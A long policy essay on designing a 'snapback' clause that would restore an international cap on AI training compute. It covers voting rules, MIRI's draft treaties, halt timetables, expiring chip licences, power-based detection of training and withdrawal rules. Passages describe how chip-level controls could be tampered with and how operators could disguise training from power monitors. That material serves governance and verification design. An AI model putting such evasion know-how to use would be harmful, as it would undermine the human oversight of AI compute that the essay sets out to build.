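An ordinary vote can restore a restriction quickly if everyone with a veto agrees. In Haiti's case, no permanent member of the Security Council was protecting the military or had to accept a limit on itself. In the running example, however, the state that wants to keep the higher cap would be voting on its own companies' training runs.

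### Why the voting default matters

The same divided council can reach opposite results depending on the question before it. Suppose a council of fifteen decides by a majority of those voting. Seven members want the old cap back, seven want to keep the higher one, and one abstains. A council of two might also split evenly:

| Council | Ordinary vote on restoring 10^24 FLOP | Reverse vote on keeping 10^26 FLOP |
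|---|---|---|
| Fifteen members, split 7–7 with one abstention | Motion fails, so the higher cap stays | Motion fails, so the old cap returns |
| Two members, split 1–1 | Motion fails, so the higher cap stays | Motion fails, so the old cap returns |

In the larger council, the default matters only when neither side has a majority. It would matter more if a motion needed nine or ten votes, or if some members had vetoes, because more motions would fail.

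In a council of two, any disagreement leaves the default in place. An ordinary vote therefore lets the state that prefers the higher cap keep it. A reverse vote lets either state bring the old cap back, which amounts to letting each of them invoke the clause alone. The parties could let the technical body break ties instead, but then they would fight over who ran it.

### What MIRI's two drafts would do

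MIRI's two drafts differ sharply on who decides. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues' draft followed in November.

| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
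| How it decides on thresholds | Seeks consensus for 24 hours, then takes a majority vote | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical body |
| Director-General's emergency change | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
| After 30 days | Lapses unless a majority approves | Lapses unless both members approve |
| Training runs from 10^22 FLOP up to the cap | Go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the period | Need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
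| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Needs a majority | Needs consensus |

Suppose that 24 months after the resumption, one power wants the old cap back and the other objects. Under the book's draft, the Director-General could restore the 10^24 FLOP cap the same day. The permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the draft's council but no vetoes, so the objecting power would have one vote in fifteen. If every member voted, it would take eight votes to keep the old cap in force beyond day 30, and otherwise the cap would go back up to 10^26. The council can meet with ten members present, and then six votes would be enough.

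Changes to the thresholds start with the Director-General, so if the Director-General refused to act, the power that wanted the old cap back would have difficulty restoring it. It could try to have the council replace the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds majority. It could also hope that the agency would order a pause for every run above the old cap. Under the book's draft, such a pause needs no council vote and has no time limit, but the parties would have to extend the agency's authority to order pauses to the larger runs when they raised the cap.

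The November draft keeps the emergency power but weakens it. Under Article III, an emergency change stays in force for thirty days and then needs the council's approval, "subject to the veto power of each Executive Council member". The article also gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the article that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed". Depending on whether the veto applies during the thirty days, an objecting member might have to accept the old cap for that time or might be able to cancel the change the same day. Either way, the old cap could not last longer than thirty days without that member's consent, unless the Director-General could issue a new emergency change on day 31, which Article III does not settle in either draft.

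However, the power that wanted the old cap could also block training through inspections. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, inspectors from both countries have to approve it in writing at the training site, and "either may withhold approval". If the parties kept this rule when they raised the cap, one power could refuse every new run in the other's data centres above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the old cap. The other power would surely do the same in return, so both countries' large-scale training would wind down without a vote.

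This would be a crude snapback. The inspectors could stop approving runs without a trigger or evidence, and nothing would oblige them to start again. Runs they had already approved could continue, because only the technical body can order a pause and the other power could veto the order. Companies would also hesitate to build data centres for 10^26 FLOP runs if a rival government's inspectors could refuse each one. The parties would therefore have good reason to drop the rule when training resumes, which would also end the inspectors' power to block runs.

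Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council, with some justification, as a reflection of geopolitical realities. Under the book's draft, eight other states could outvote China or the United States but could not make either switch off a data centre. The drawback of the November version is that the state most likely to object can always block a lasting return to the limits.

The emergency power would become a real snapback if a threshold lowered by the Director-General stayed in force after thirty days unless the council voted to raise it. This new default should apply only to tightening, because the drafts let the Director-General change thresholds in either direction. In the November version, each power would also have to give up its veto over tightening. That would be a large concession, because one official with the support of one government could then hold both countries to 10^24 FLOP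 indefinitely.

### How the number of invokers changes the odds

Suppose each possible invoker has a 3% chance each year of invoking the clause wrongly, through bad faith or an honest mistake, and that they act independently. With n invokers, the chance of at least one wrongful notice in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)^n

That gives about 6% for two invokers and 37% for fifteen. Over the 24 months of the running example, the figures rise to about 11% and 60%.

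Silence needs an assumption too. If each invoker would fail to act on 30% of real dangers, the rules compare as follows:

| Who has to act | Wrongful use in a year | Real dangers on which the clause fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| A single invoker | 3% | 30% |
| Either of two | 6% | 9% |
| Both of two | 0.09% | 51% |
| Any one of fifteen | 37% | Almost none |
| Any two of fifteen | 7% | Almost none |
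| Any three of fifteen | 0.9% | Almost none |

Requiring both leading states to agree almost eliminates wrongful use, but the clause then fails in half of the cases where it is needed. The real failure rate could well be higher, because the state in the lead has more to lose. If that state stayed silent about 60% of dangers and its rival about 10%, requiring both to agree would miss 64% of dangers, while letting either act alone would miss 6%.

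The table's figures assume that states act independently, which is the only reason any three of fifteen looks like the best rule by a wide margin. In practice, many states would follow one of the two leading powers. If all fifteen belonged to two blocs, and the members of each bloc always acted together, either bloc could produce three signatures whenever its leader wanted. Wrongful use would go back up to 6% and missed dangers to 9%, the same as with two invokers. Requiring a signature from each bloc would be the same as requiring both leading states to sign.

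Those who can invoke a clause also often stay silent for the same reason. Either of the two officials in Bosnia could have acted alone, so on these figures there should have been only a 9% chance that neither would. Neither did, and the same hesitant governments backed them both.

A wrongful notice does less harm if its effect is temporary. If either leading state could bring back the old cap for 30 days, a 6% yearly chance of misuse would mean losing an average of about two days of large-scale training a year. That seems a small loss in exchange for cutting missed dangers from 51% to 9%. Somebody other than the two rivals, such as the technical body, could then decide whether to keep the old cap for longer.

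### Safeguards against bad faith

The book's draft already contains safeguards for a far more drastic power. As a last resort, it lets states sabotage or even attack facilities that are developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. A state that does so must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council later reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and can call for sanctions if it was not.

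A snapback notice could include a similar statement, with evidence attached. A government that had to publish its case would find it harder to invoke the clause over an unrelated trade dispute. But the evidence might expose an informant, or show criminals how a model had broken into a bank. The November draft would partly solve this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces. Both governments could then see the full evidence while the public got a summary. A state could still withhold what its own spies had found.

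A rapid technical review could test the evidence, but it should come after the old cap has returned. Otherwise, companies could use the review period to finish their runs. The book's draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, so a review within a few weeks seems feasible. The reviewers may well fail to agree, so the parties need a default. A sensible one would be to lift the restored cap early only if the reviewers clearly find that no trigger had fired. If the reviewers could only advise, as in the Iran deal, a state acting in bad faith would ignore them.

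The parties could also require the invoker to stop its own large training runs before the others have to. A state's warning of danger is more believable if it has already halted its companies' most valuable projects. This requirement works poorly against a state with no large runs to stop, which is a reason not to let every party invoke the clause alone. It could also deter a leading state from giving an honest warning, because stopping first would give its rival a head start. Since a rival could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days, the invoker should have to stop at most a day or two before the others, with inspectors confirming that it has done so.

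Without a limit on repeated use, a state could keep the old cap in force permanently by sending a new notice every thirty days. Both MIRI drafts address a similar problem by limiting inspections of suspected sites to twenty per country per year, a number the council can change.

A fixed quota of notices would be risky for a snapback, because a state might use up its notices before a real danger arose. States might also fail to report a current problem in order to save a notice for a worse one. It would be better to penalise only notices that the reviewers had clearly rejected. For example, for a year after a rejection, the state could invoke the clause only with the support of the technical body or a state outside its own bloc.

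## Getting from notice to halted training

The UN sanctions on Iran returned at midnight GMT because a deadline had passed. A training cap could come back into force in the same way, but a training run continues until a company stops it or the chips stop working. In the running example, companies in both states may be partway through runs of 10^26 FLOP when the notice arrives. Governments, companies and inspectors then all have to act, and a delay by any one of them could let a run finish.

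### The first three days

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" for everything governments would need to halt AI development on demand, including laws and institutions as well as technology. They leave most of the design open, such as who would give the order and which parts governments would have to build well in advance. For the running example, a workable timetable might be:

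| Time after notice | Who acts | What they do | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Technical body | Records the notice and tells both governments | A government denies receiving it |
| 6 hours | Both governments | Order companies to stop every run past 10^24 FLOP and let no other run pass it | Power use at large data centres doesn't fall |
| 24 hours | Companies, with inspectors present | Save a last checkpoint of each stopped run and seal it | A checkpoint is missing or older than the run's records imply |
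| 24 hours, then continuously | Inspectors | Check that training has stopped | Power readings look like training, chip hours are unexplained, or guards turn inspectors away |
| 72 hours, then weekly | Technical body | Reports to both states and lists every site it could not check | The report is late or omits known sites |

The technical body should record the notice without judging its merits. Otherwise, a dispute like the one over the American notice in 2020 could delay the freeze for weeks. The body must still confirm that the notice is genuine, since a hacker might send a false one.

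The governments' order is an interim freeze. It lasts while the states argue about the notice, and then either ends or is replaced by the restored limit.

Companies should save a checkpoint before they stop, so that they lose almost no work if the notice turns out to be wrong. They could seal the file by encrypting it under a key that neither they nor their government holds alone. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of the file so they could later check that nobody had changed it. Sealing the file doesn't prove that no other copy exists, so inspectors still have to watch the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more automatic version called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body controls the key. They estimate that it is one to five years away.

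A halt order may not reach every site. Barnett and Scher point out that American AI companies use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, which could complicate a shutdown, so each government's order should bind the parent company wherever its chips are. They also ask whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data centre. If a company ignored the order, for example, the data centre's operator could disconnect the cluster, or the electricity supplier could cut its power.

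### How much training fits into a notice period

The computation a cluster performs is:

computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4×10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in just over 29 days and pass 10^24 in about seven hours, which is why the governments' order has a six-hour deadline.

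| Delay before training stops | An arrangement with that delay | Computation in that time | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | AISI's response to its July 2026 incident | 1.4×10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| 1 day | A chip licence that lasts a day | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 3% |
| 5 days | The Yugoslav sanctions rule | 1.7×10^25 FLOP | 17% |
| 30 days | The Security Council stage of the Iran snapback | 1.0×10^26 FLOP | 103% |
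| 65 days | The whole Iran procedure | 2.2×10^26 FLOP | 222% |

If the notice period were as long as the Iran deal's, a company could start a training run on the day of the notice and finish it before the old cap returned. Every run already in progress on a similar cluster could finish too.

Shortening the argument before the freeze would help, but not enough. If the states argue for T days first, this cluster can finish any run that has less than T × 3.4×10^24 FLOP left. Even a five-day argument would let companies finish runs that were at least 83% complete. Companies could also move chips from other work to their most advanced run, and three such clusters working together would need only ten days for a complete run. Any delay could let a run finish, so the freeze has to start at notice and the states have to argue afterwards.

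A wrongful freeze is easier to undo than a late one. If a freeze proves unwarranted, companies can load their checkpoints and continue. But if the states argue before freezing training and the danger is real, companies may meanwhile train another dangerous model that nobody can reliably delete.

A wrongful freeze still costs money. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3.1 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day wastes about $2.1 million, and a 30-day freeze wastes about $64 million. For ten such clusters, the waste would be about $640 million. The real loss could be smaller, because companies could use the chips to run existing models. It could also be much larger if a delayed model would have earned billions, or if companies in a country outside the agreement caught up.

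The states could set up a fund to compensate companies for wrongful freezes, which would give companies less reason to resist a freeze. If either state could invoke the clause, and each had a 3% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the expected cost of idle chips would be about $4 million a year for each cluster.

### Licences that expire

An order to stop relies on somebody obeying it, whereas an expiring chip licence would make the chips stop by default. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence.

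A chip's owner could block a remote "stop" signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a licence that expires is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. Such a licence works much like a reverse vote, since large-scale training ends unless somebody acts to continue it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how such a chip could work:

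1. A small security circuit in the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in every chip, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

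If the authority refuses to renew licences, chips that have just received one keep working until it runs out, so the length of the licence matters a great deal for a snapback. The cluster in the running example could perform another 2.4×10^25 FLOP on a one-week licence, or complete three full runs on a three-month one. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down chips by accident. A snapback needs licences that last hours, or a day at most, and therefore very reliable backup channels for renewing them.

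The quickest version would use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a firmware update might be able to add licences to existing AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that this would take less than a year, and note that Intel already sells processor features that customers unlock remotely. But they rate the firmware approach's resistance to tampering as low. Petrie's more secure design would have to be built into new chips, and it existed only on paper when it was published in September 2025.

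Even with new chips, anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Older chips would lack the licensing circuits. Petrie is mainly concerned with a criminal or other private group with about a billion dollars, but a hostile state that rejected the snapback would be harder to stop because it would have its own chip engineers and years to prepare. It would probably still have to tamper with thousands of chips in data centres that inspectors were watching.

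A simple licence is also unselective, because once it expires, the chip can neither train new models nor run existing ones. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that tracks how much computation has gone into each model. This processor could block any operation that would take a model past 10^24 FLOP while allowing other work. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems are unsolved, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take several years.

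### Keys that several states hold

Somebody has to sign the licences, and whoever does so controls the snapback. If each state signed for its own chips, it could keep them running whatever its rival wanted. The states could instead share the power to sign:

| Signatures needed to renew the higher cap | Who can bring the old cap back |
|---|---|
| Both states | Either state, by refusing to sign |
| Either state | The two states, if both refuse |
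| Any two of the two states and the technical body | Any two of them, if both refuse |

A state that has found a danger can act alone only if both signatures are required. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a similar scheme in which a group of major states must all sign any change to the rules on the chips. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months. If the states have not agreed on new rules by then, the chips lock down or revert to a stricter set.

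Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could coerce the others by withholding its signature. The danger is greatest if that state has found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would then disable only the other states' chips. They suggest letting a majority extend the current rules when the states disagree. That would defeat a snapback, because the current rules would be the ones with the higher cap.

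A better answer would be for the chips to revert, on expiry, to the old cap of 10^24 FLOP but still run existing models. A refusal to sign would then not cut off hospitals or businesses, so it would be a weaker threat. But Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback would be very hard to build into early flexHEGs. Until it exists, the states would have to choose between a hardware snapback that also stops existing models and one that relies on companies to obey.

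Shared keys also leave room for cheating. If the rules let one state sign an extension alone, it could publicly agree to restore the old cap while secretly extending the higher one for some of its chips. Requiring both states' signatures prevents this, and chips that report which rules they are running would make other cheating easier to detect.

The states should also avoid what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. A ratchet would make a snapback impossible, though chip owners might like one because it protects them from new demands after they have bought the hardware.

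### Telling training from ordinary use

If the freeze allows companies to keep running existing models, inspectors have to distinguish this use from training. During a large training run, the chips switch about once a second between intense calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Ordinary use of a model produces a less regular pattern.

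*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations of operators who did not try to hide their training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so inspectors who relied on single periods would get about three false alarms a day at each site.

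Longer observation works much better. Against the most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues found, a full day of readings still detected at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the cluster in the running example would need 56 to 107 days instead of 29.

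These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one. Other kinds of computing with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly says that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation.

Researchers have taken measurements closer to the chips on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electrical current flowing into Nvidia H200 chips, and Kimpson and colleagues cite another 2026 result in which a probe on the supply cables identified training with 97% accuracy. Inspectors would find it much harder to fit and guard probes on 100,000 chips than to install one meter at the building's power supply.

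Records can fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes certificates that state how much computation each job used. If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they were running, the operator can account for all of that time only by disclosing every job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so inspectors can later check the declared jobs against it. Both methods must be running before the notice arrives, because nobody can reconstruct missing records afterwards.

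### What American chip bills would add

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering a narrower control, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

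The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow and that the bill would accept "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for. The larger limitation for a snapback is that the bill is meant to track where exported chips are. That would help inspectors find hidden clusters abroad, but it would not stop any chip from training, and the bill would not cover chips in American data centres because they are not exports.

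### Legal power to stop a run

A treaty binds states, but the companies that train models answer to domestic law. If a government has no legal power to stop a training run, the snapback can put the government in breach of the treaty without stopping the run. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so.

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could act quickly against a single company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

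That case concerned access to finished models. Export controls regulate who may receive a technology, but a company can train a model in an American data centre without sending anything abroad. The government could perhaps pressure the company by threatening to block exports of the resulting model, but the company could finish training and wait for the policy to change. A rival state would also have little reason to rely on export controls when their use against training is legally uncertain.

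The European Union has clearer powers over models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The prospect of losing European customers might deter a company from starting a large run. It would be less likely to stop a run outside the EU once the company had paid for most of it, especially if the company wanted the model for its own research.

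Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more direct power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he outlined would let the US government block risky training and would have outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. Blocking training goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June proposed a power to "block or deter the deployment" of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

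Of these powers, only the one Amodei proposes would clearly apply to a run before it finished, and it is still a proposal. It would also have to change to work with a snapback, which requires an order against every run above the old cap, including runs that may be safe. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a government that had to show that each run was risky could spend weeks on every case.

Both states in the running example would therefore need a law that makes the freeze a legal duty as soon as a notice arrives. The law should keep the freeze in force while companies challenge it in court, and set penalties that exceed what a company could gain by finishing a run. Both states should pass these laws before training resumes and test them by halting a few real runs for an hour. If either state later repealed its law, the other could treat the repeal as a breach trigger.

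### Paying and appointing inspectors in advance

An AI power that opposed a snapback could obstruct the inspectors, as Russia and China obstructed the expert panel on Iran. It could withhold money, visas or its approval of a new chief inspector. The parties therefore need to settle everything that would otherwise require that power's consent before training resumes.

Inspection would cost a modest amount. Suppose inspectors cover 50 large data centres, with one person from each of the two states on duty at all times. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so the inspectorate needs about 500. At $200,000 each, including travel and equipment, they would cost $100 million a year. Funding them for the 24 months of the running example and another year after a snapback would cost $300 million, about a tenth of the price of the chips in a single 100,000-chip cluster.

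Both states should pay that money into a fund before the higher cap takes effect, and the technical body should be able to spend it without further approval. If a state stopped topping up the fund, its rival would then have at least a year's warning before inspections suffered. The inspectors should have their visas, site passes and meters from the day training resumes, because a state that objects to the snapback would have reason to delay issuing them later.

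Inspectors' appointments need a default too. Their mandate should continue for as long as the clause or a restored limit is in force, with no renewal vote. Any state could object to an inspector on security grounds, but that inspector would keep working until a replacement arrived from a pre-approved list. If the states could not agree on a new chief inspector, the existing one would stay in office, and a named deputy would take over if the chief died or resigned.

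## Setting when the clause expires, how the restored limit ends and what withdrawal does

Permanent inspectors would be of little use if the right to invoke the clause expired while they were still working. Under the Iran deal, that right ended on a fixed date, 18 October 2025, but the sanctions it restored have no end date. An AI agreement would need to set when the right to invoke the clause expires, when a restored limit ends, and what happens if a state withdraws.

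### The pressure of a deadline

In practice, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had to act well before the right legally expired on 18 October. They wanted the 30-day countdown to finish before 1 October, when Russia would take over the Security Council presidency and could raise procedural obstacles. They therefore set themselves a deadline of 31 August, according to the Soufan Center (2025).

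A later expiry date would have let the Europeans wait for more evidence or for negotiations. An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles recommended extending the date, because the Europeans would lose their leverage whether they used the clause or let it lapse. But the Europeans wanted Iran to account for its enriched uranium in return. Many Iranian officials saw that uranium as their last bargaining chip with the United States, according to the European Leadership Network's *A narrow path forward*.

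In July 2015, the six powers that negotiated the deal and the European Union told the UN Secretary-General that after ten years they would seek a new resolution to extend the snapback for another five (Security Council Report, 2015). Any permanent member could have vetoed that resolution. By September 2025, Russia and China were offering an extension of only six months.

In the running example, suppose the right to invoke the clause expires 25 months after training resumes. In month 24, tests suggest a 20% chance that the new models are seriously dangerous, and three more months of testing would settle the question. If the right didn't expire, a state could finish the tests before deciding, but with a month left it has to invoke the clause without the results or lose the right. If states always invoked it in such cases, four out of five returns to the limit would be unnecessary, and if they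 never did, the right would have expired in the cases where the danger was real.

A deadline also gives parties a reason to stall. A company could put off tests that might give worrying results, and its government could delay inspectors, until the right to restore the limit had expired.

### Alternatives to a fixed date

If the right to restore the limit never expires, nobody has to hurry to use it. But companies would have to plan for a possible return indefinitely, and governments would have to go on tracking chips. The old cap would also become less effective as training methods improved. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a run that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start would need only 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours. A permanent right is therefore only useful if the parties keep updating the limit it restores.

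Under renewal by default, the right would continue for another year unless both states agreed to end it. Arms control treaties have tended to expire unless the parties agreed to extend them. In February 2021, two days before New START was due to expire, the United States and Russia extended it by five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. Finke also recommends a fixed term for an AI agreement, lasting five years, after which the parties could agree to add two more.

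Finke acknowledges that a fixed term lets developers who expect no renewal spend the last months preparing to expand, and gives everyone with a stake in the outcome an obvious time to lobby. Renewal by default weakens both incentives, because blocking a vote no longer ends the right to restore the limit. But it also lets either state keep the clause in force after the danger has passed.

The right could instead end when the evidence supports ending it. For instance, the technical body might first have to find that models trained near 10^26 FLOP had run for two years without a serious incident, and that independent reviewers could rule out the main dangers. This test fits the purpose of the clause best, but safety is as hard to prove here as when the states first raise the cap. The test also makes sense only for hazard triggers, because if the right to respond to a breach expired while a cap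 was still in force, a state could start cheating the next day.

Renewal by default is probably the best of these options, and the evidence can help the states decide together when to end the right. If they insist on a fixed date, an open investigation should at least postpone it, so that the state with three months of testing left could finish its tests before deciding. The parties would have to limit the extension to perhaps six months, or a state could keep an investigation open forever.

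### Getting out of a restored limit

The UN sanctions on Iran were still in effect a year after they returned, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Lifting them would take an ordinary Security Council resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. France and the United Kingdom, two of the states that restored the sanctions, can therefore each keep them in place indefinitely.

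A restored training cap could end in several ways:

| How the limit ends | Effect on a state thinking of invoking it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses after 90 days unless both states renew it | Invoking is a small step, so honest and false notices both become likelier | A state that objects only has to wait |
| It continues until both states agree to lift it | An honest state may hesitate, while a lagging state has more to gain | Either state can keep it forever |
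| It rises in stages as a named problem is fixed | The state has to specify what is wrong and what would put it right | Some problems have no known fix |

Whether a false notice is worthwhile for a state acting in bad faith depends heavily on how long it expects the limit to last. Suppose holding back its rival is worth $500 million a month to a lagging state, and the halt costs its own companies $200 million a month. A false notice then earns it $300 million a month. If the penalties and lost trust cost it $1 billion, the state comes out ahead only if the limit lasts more than about 100 days, so a 90-day limit would narrowly deter it. If lifting the limit required both states' consent, the lagging state could refuse for years.

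An endless limit also gives the other state a reason to leave. At the earlier estimate of $64 million per cluster for every 30 days idle, ten clusters would waste about $7.7 billion a year, not counting the income from the models they would have trained. These losses grow every month, while much of the harm from leaving, such as damage to the state's reputation, comes at once. If a government expects the limit never to end, the losses from staying will eventually outweigh the harm from leaving, so it may as well leave early.

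Lifting the restored cap in stages gives the state a reason to stay in the agreement. If the problem was a secret training run, the state could seal the resulting model, register the hidden chips and accept extra inspections for three months. The cap could then rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and to 10^26 after a further period without violations.

A limit restored because of a dangerous model is harder to end. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It lets its agency pause a class of training runs "until they deem it safe", which gives a developer no specific target. A snapback notice should describe the dangerous behaviour and the tests a corrected model would have to pass. If nobody knows how to correct the model, the limit should stay, but the clause could require the technical body to report every six months on what evidence is still missing.

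The technical body's certificate should raise the cap unless both states object. If one objection were enough, either state could again hold the limit in place forever.

### Leaving the agreement

A party can get around any snapback by withdrawing. Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if the Europeans restored the sanctions, though Grajewski (2025), in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, thought this might be a bluff. Inspectors had already lost so much access that a formal exit might have changed little in practice.

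A year later, Iranian lawmakers were trying to speed up a bill to leave the treaty (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had made no decision and tied the threat to American and Israeli actions (Sputnik, *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, parliament was still waiting for the leadership to decide (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). Iran had been at war with both countries since February, so its threats are poor evidence of what the sanctions alone would have led it to do.

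Most treaties require notice before a state leaves. In Finke's survey, the period is three months for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six for START, and twelve for the Paris Agreement and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty's Article X requires three.

North Korea shortened even that notice period. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many other parties to the treaty have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

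An AI agreement should therefore cancel a suspended withdrawal notice, so a state that changes its mind again has to start from the beginning. It should also deal with precautionary notices. In the running example, a state that expected trouble could give four months' notice in month 20 and be free to leave just as the old cap returned in month 24. To prevent this, the notice period could start again whenever somebody invokes the snapback.

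### What four months would allow

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members can be free of the cap before a country outside the agreement could overtake them. The scenario is that this country has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be out by the time even the fastest builder finished. Four months is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

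That reasoning favours a short notice period because it treats withdrawal as a defence against outsiders. Under a snapback clause the danger is the member that withdraws, so the notice period should be long. Four months is also enough time for that member to build another data centre.

As before, assume a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. In 120 days it performs:

3.4×10^24 FLOP per day × 120 days ≈ 4.1×10^26 FLOP

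What the state could do with this depends on the rules that apply while it is leaving:

| Rule for a state that is leaving | Largest new model allowed during the notice period | Earliest new 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the restored limit, four months' notice | 10^26 FLOP, with time for four of them | Day 29 |
| Bound by the restored limit, four months' notice | 10^24 FLOP | Day 149 |
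| Bound by the restored limit, twelve months' notice | 10^24 FLOP | Day 394 |
| Bound by the restored limit, and its chips stop working when it leaves | 10^24 FLOP | Once it has replaced the chips |

After the state withdrew, no cap would apply to it. Over the next four months, the same cluster could put 4.1×10^26 FLOP into a single model, about four times the cap that the state had rejected as too dangerous or too restrictive. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt data centre could hold about 700,000 of them and would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

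These dates also assume that the state starts training from scratch. If it could reopen the checkpoint of a run that was 90% complete when the limit returned, the 100,000-chip cluster would need only three more days. After the withdrawal, the other state should therefore keep its share of the key to any sealed checkpoint.

### Making withdrawal slower and less useful

The simplest remedy is to keep the restored limit in force throughout the notice period. With four months' notice, this delays the first large model by 120 days, as the table shows. A state that has decided to leave may break the limit anyway, but inspectors would still be in its data centres and could warn the other state.

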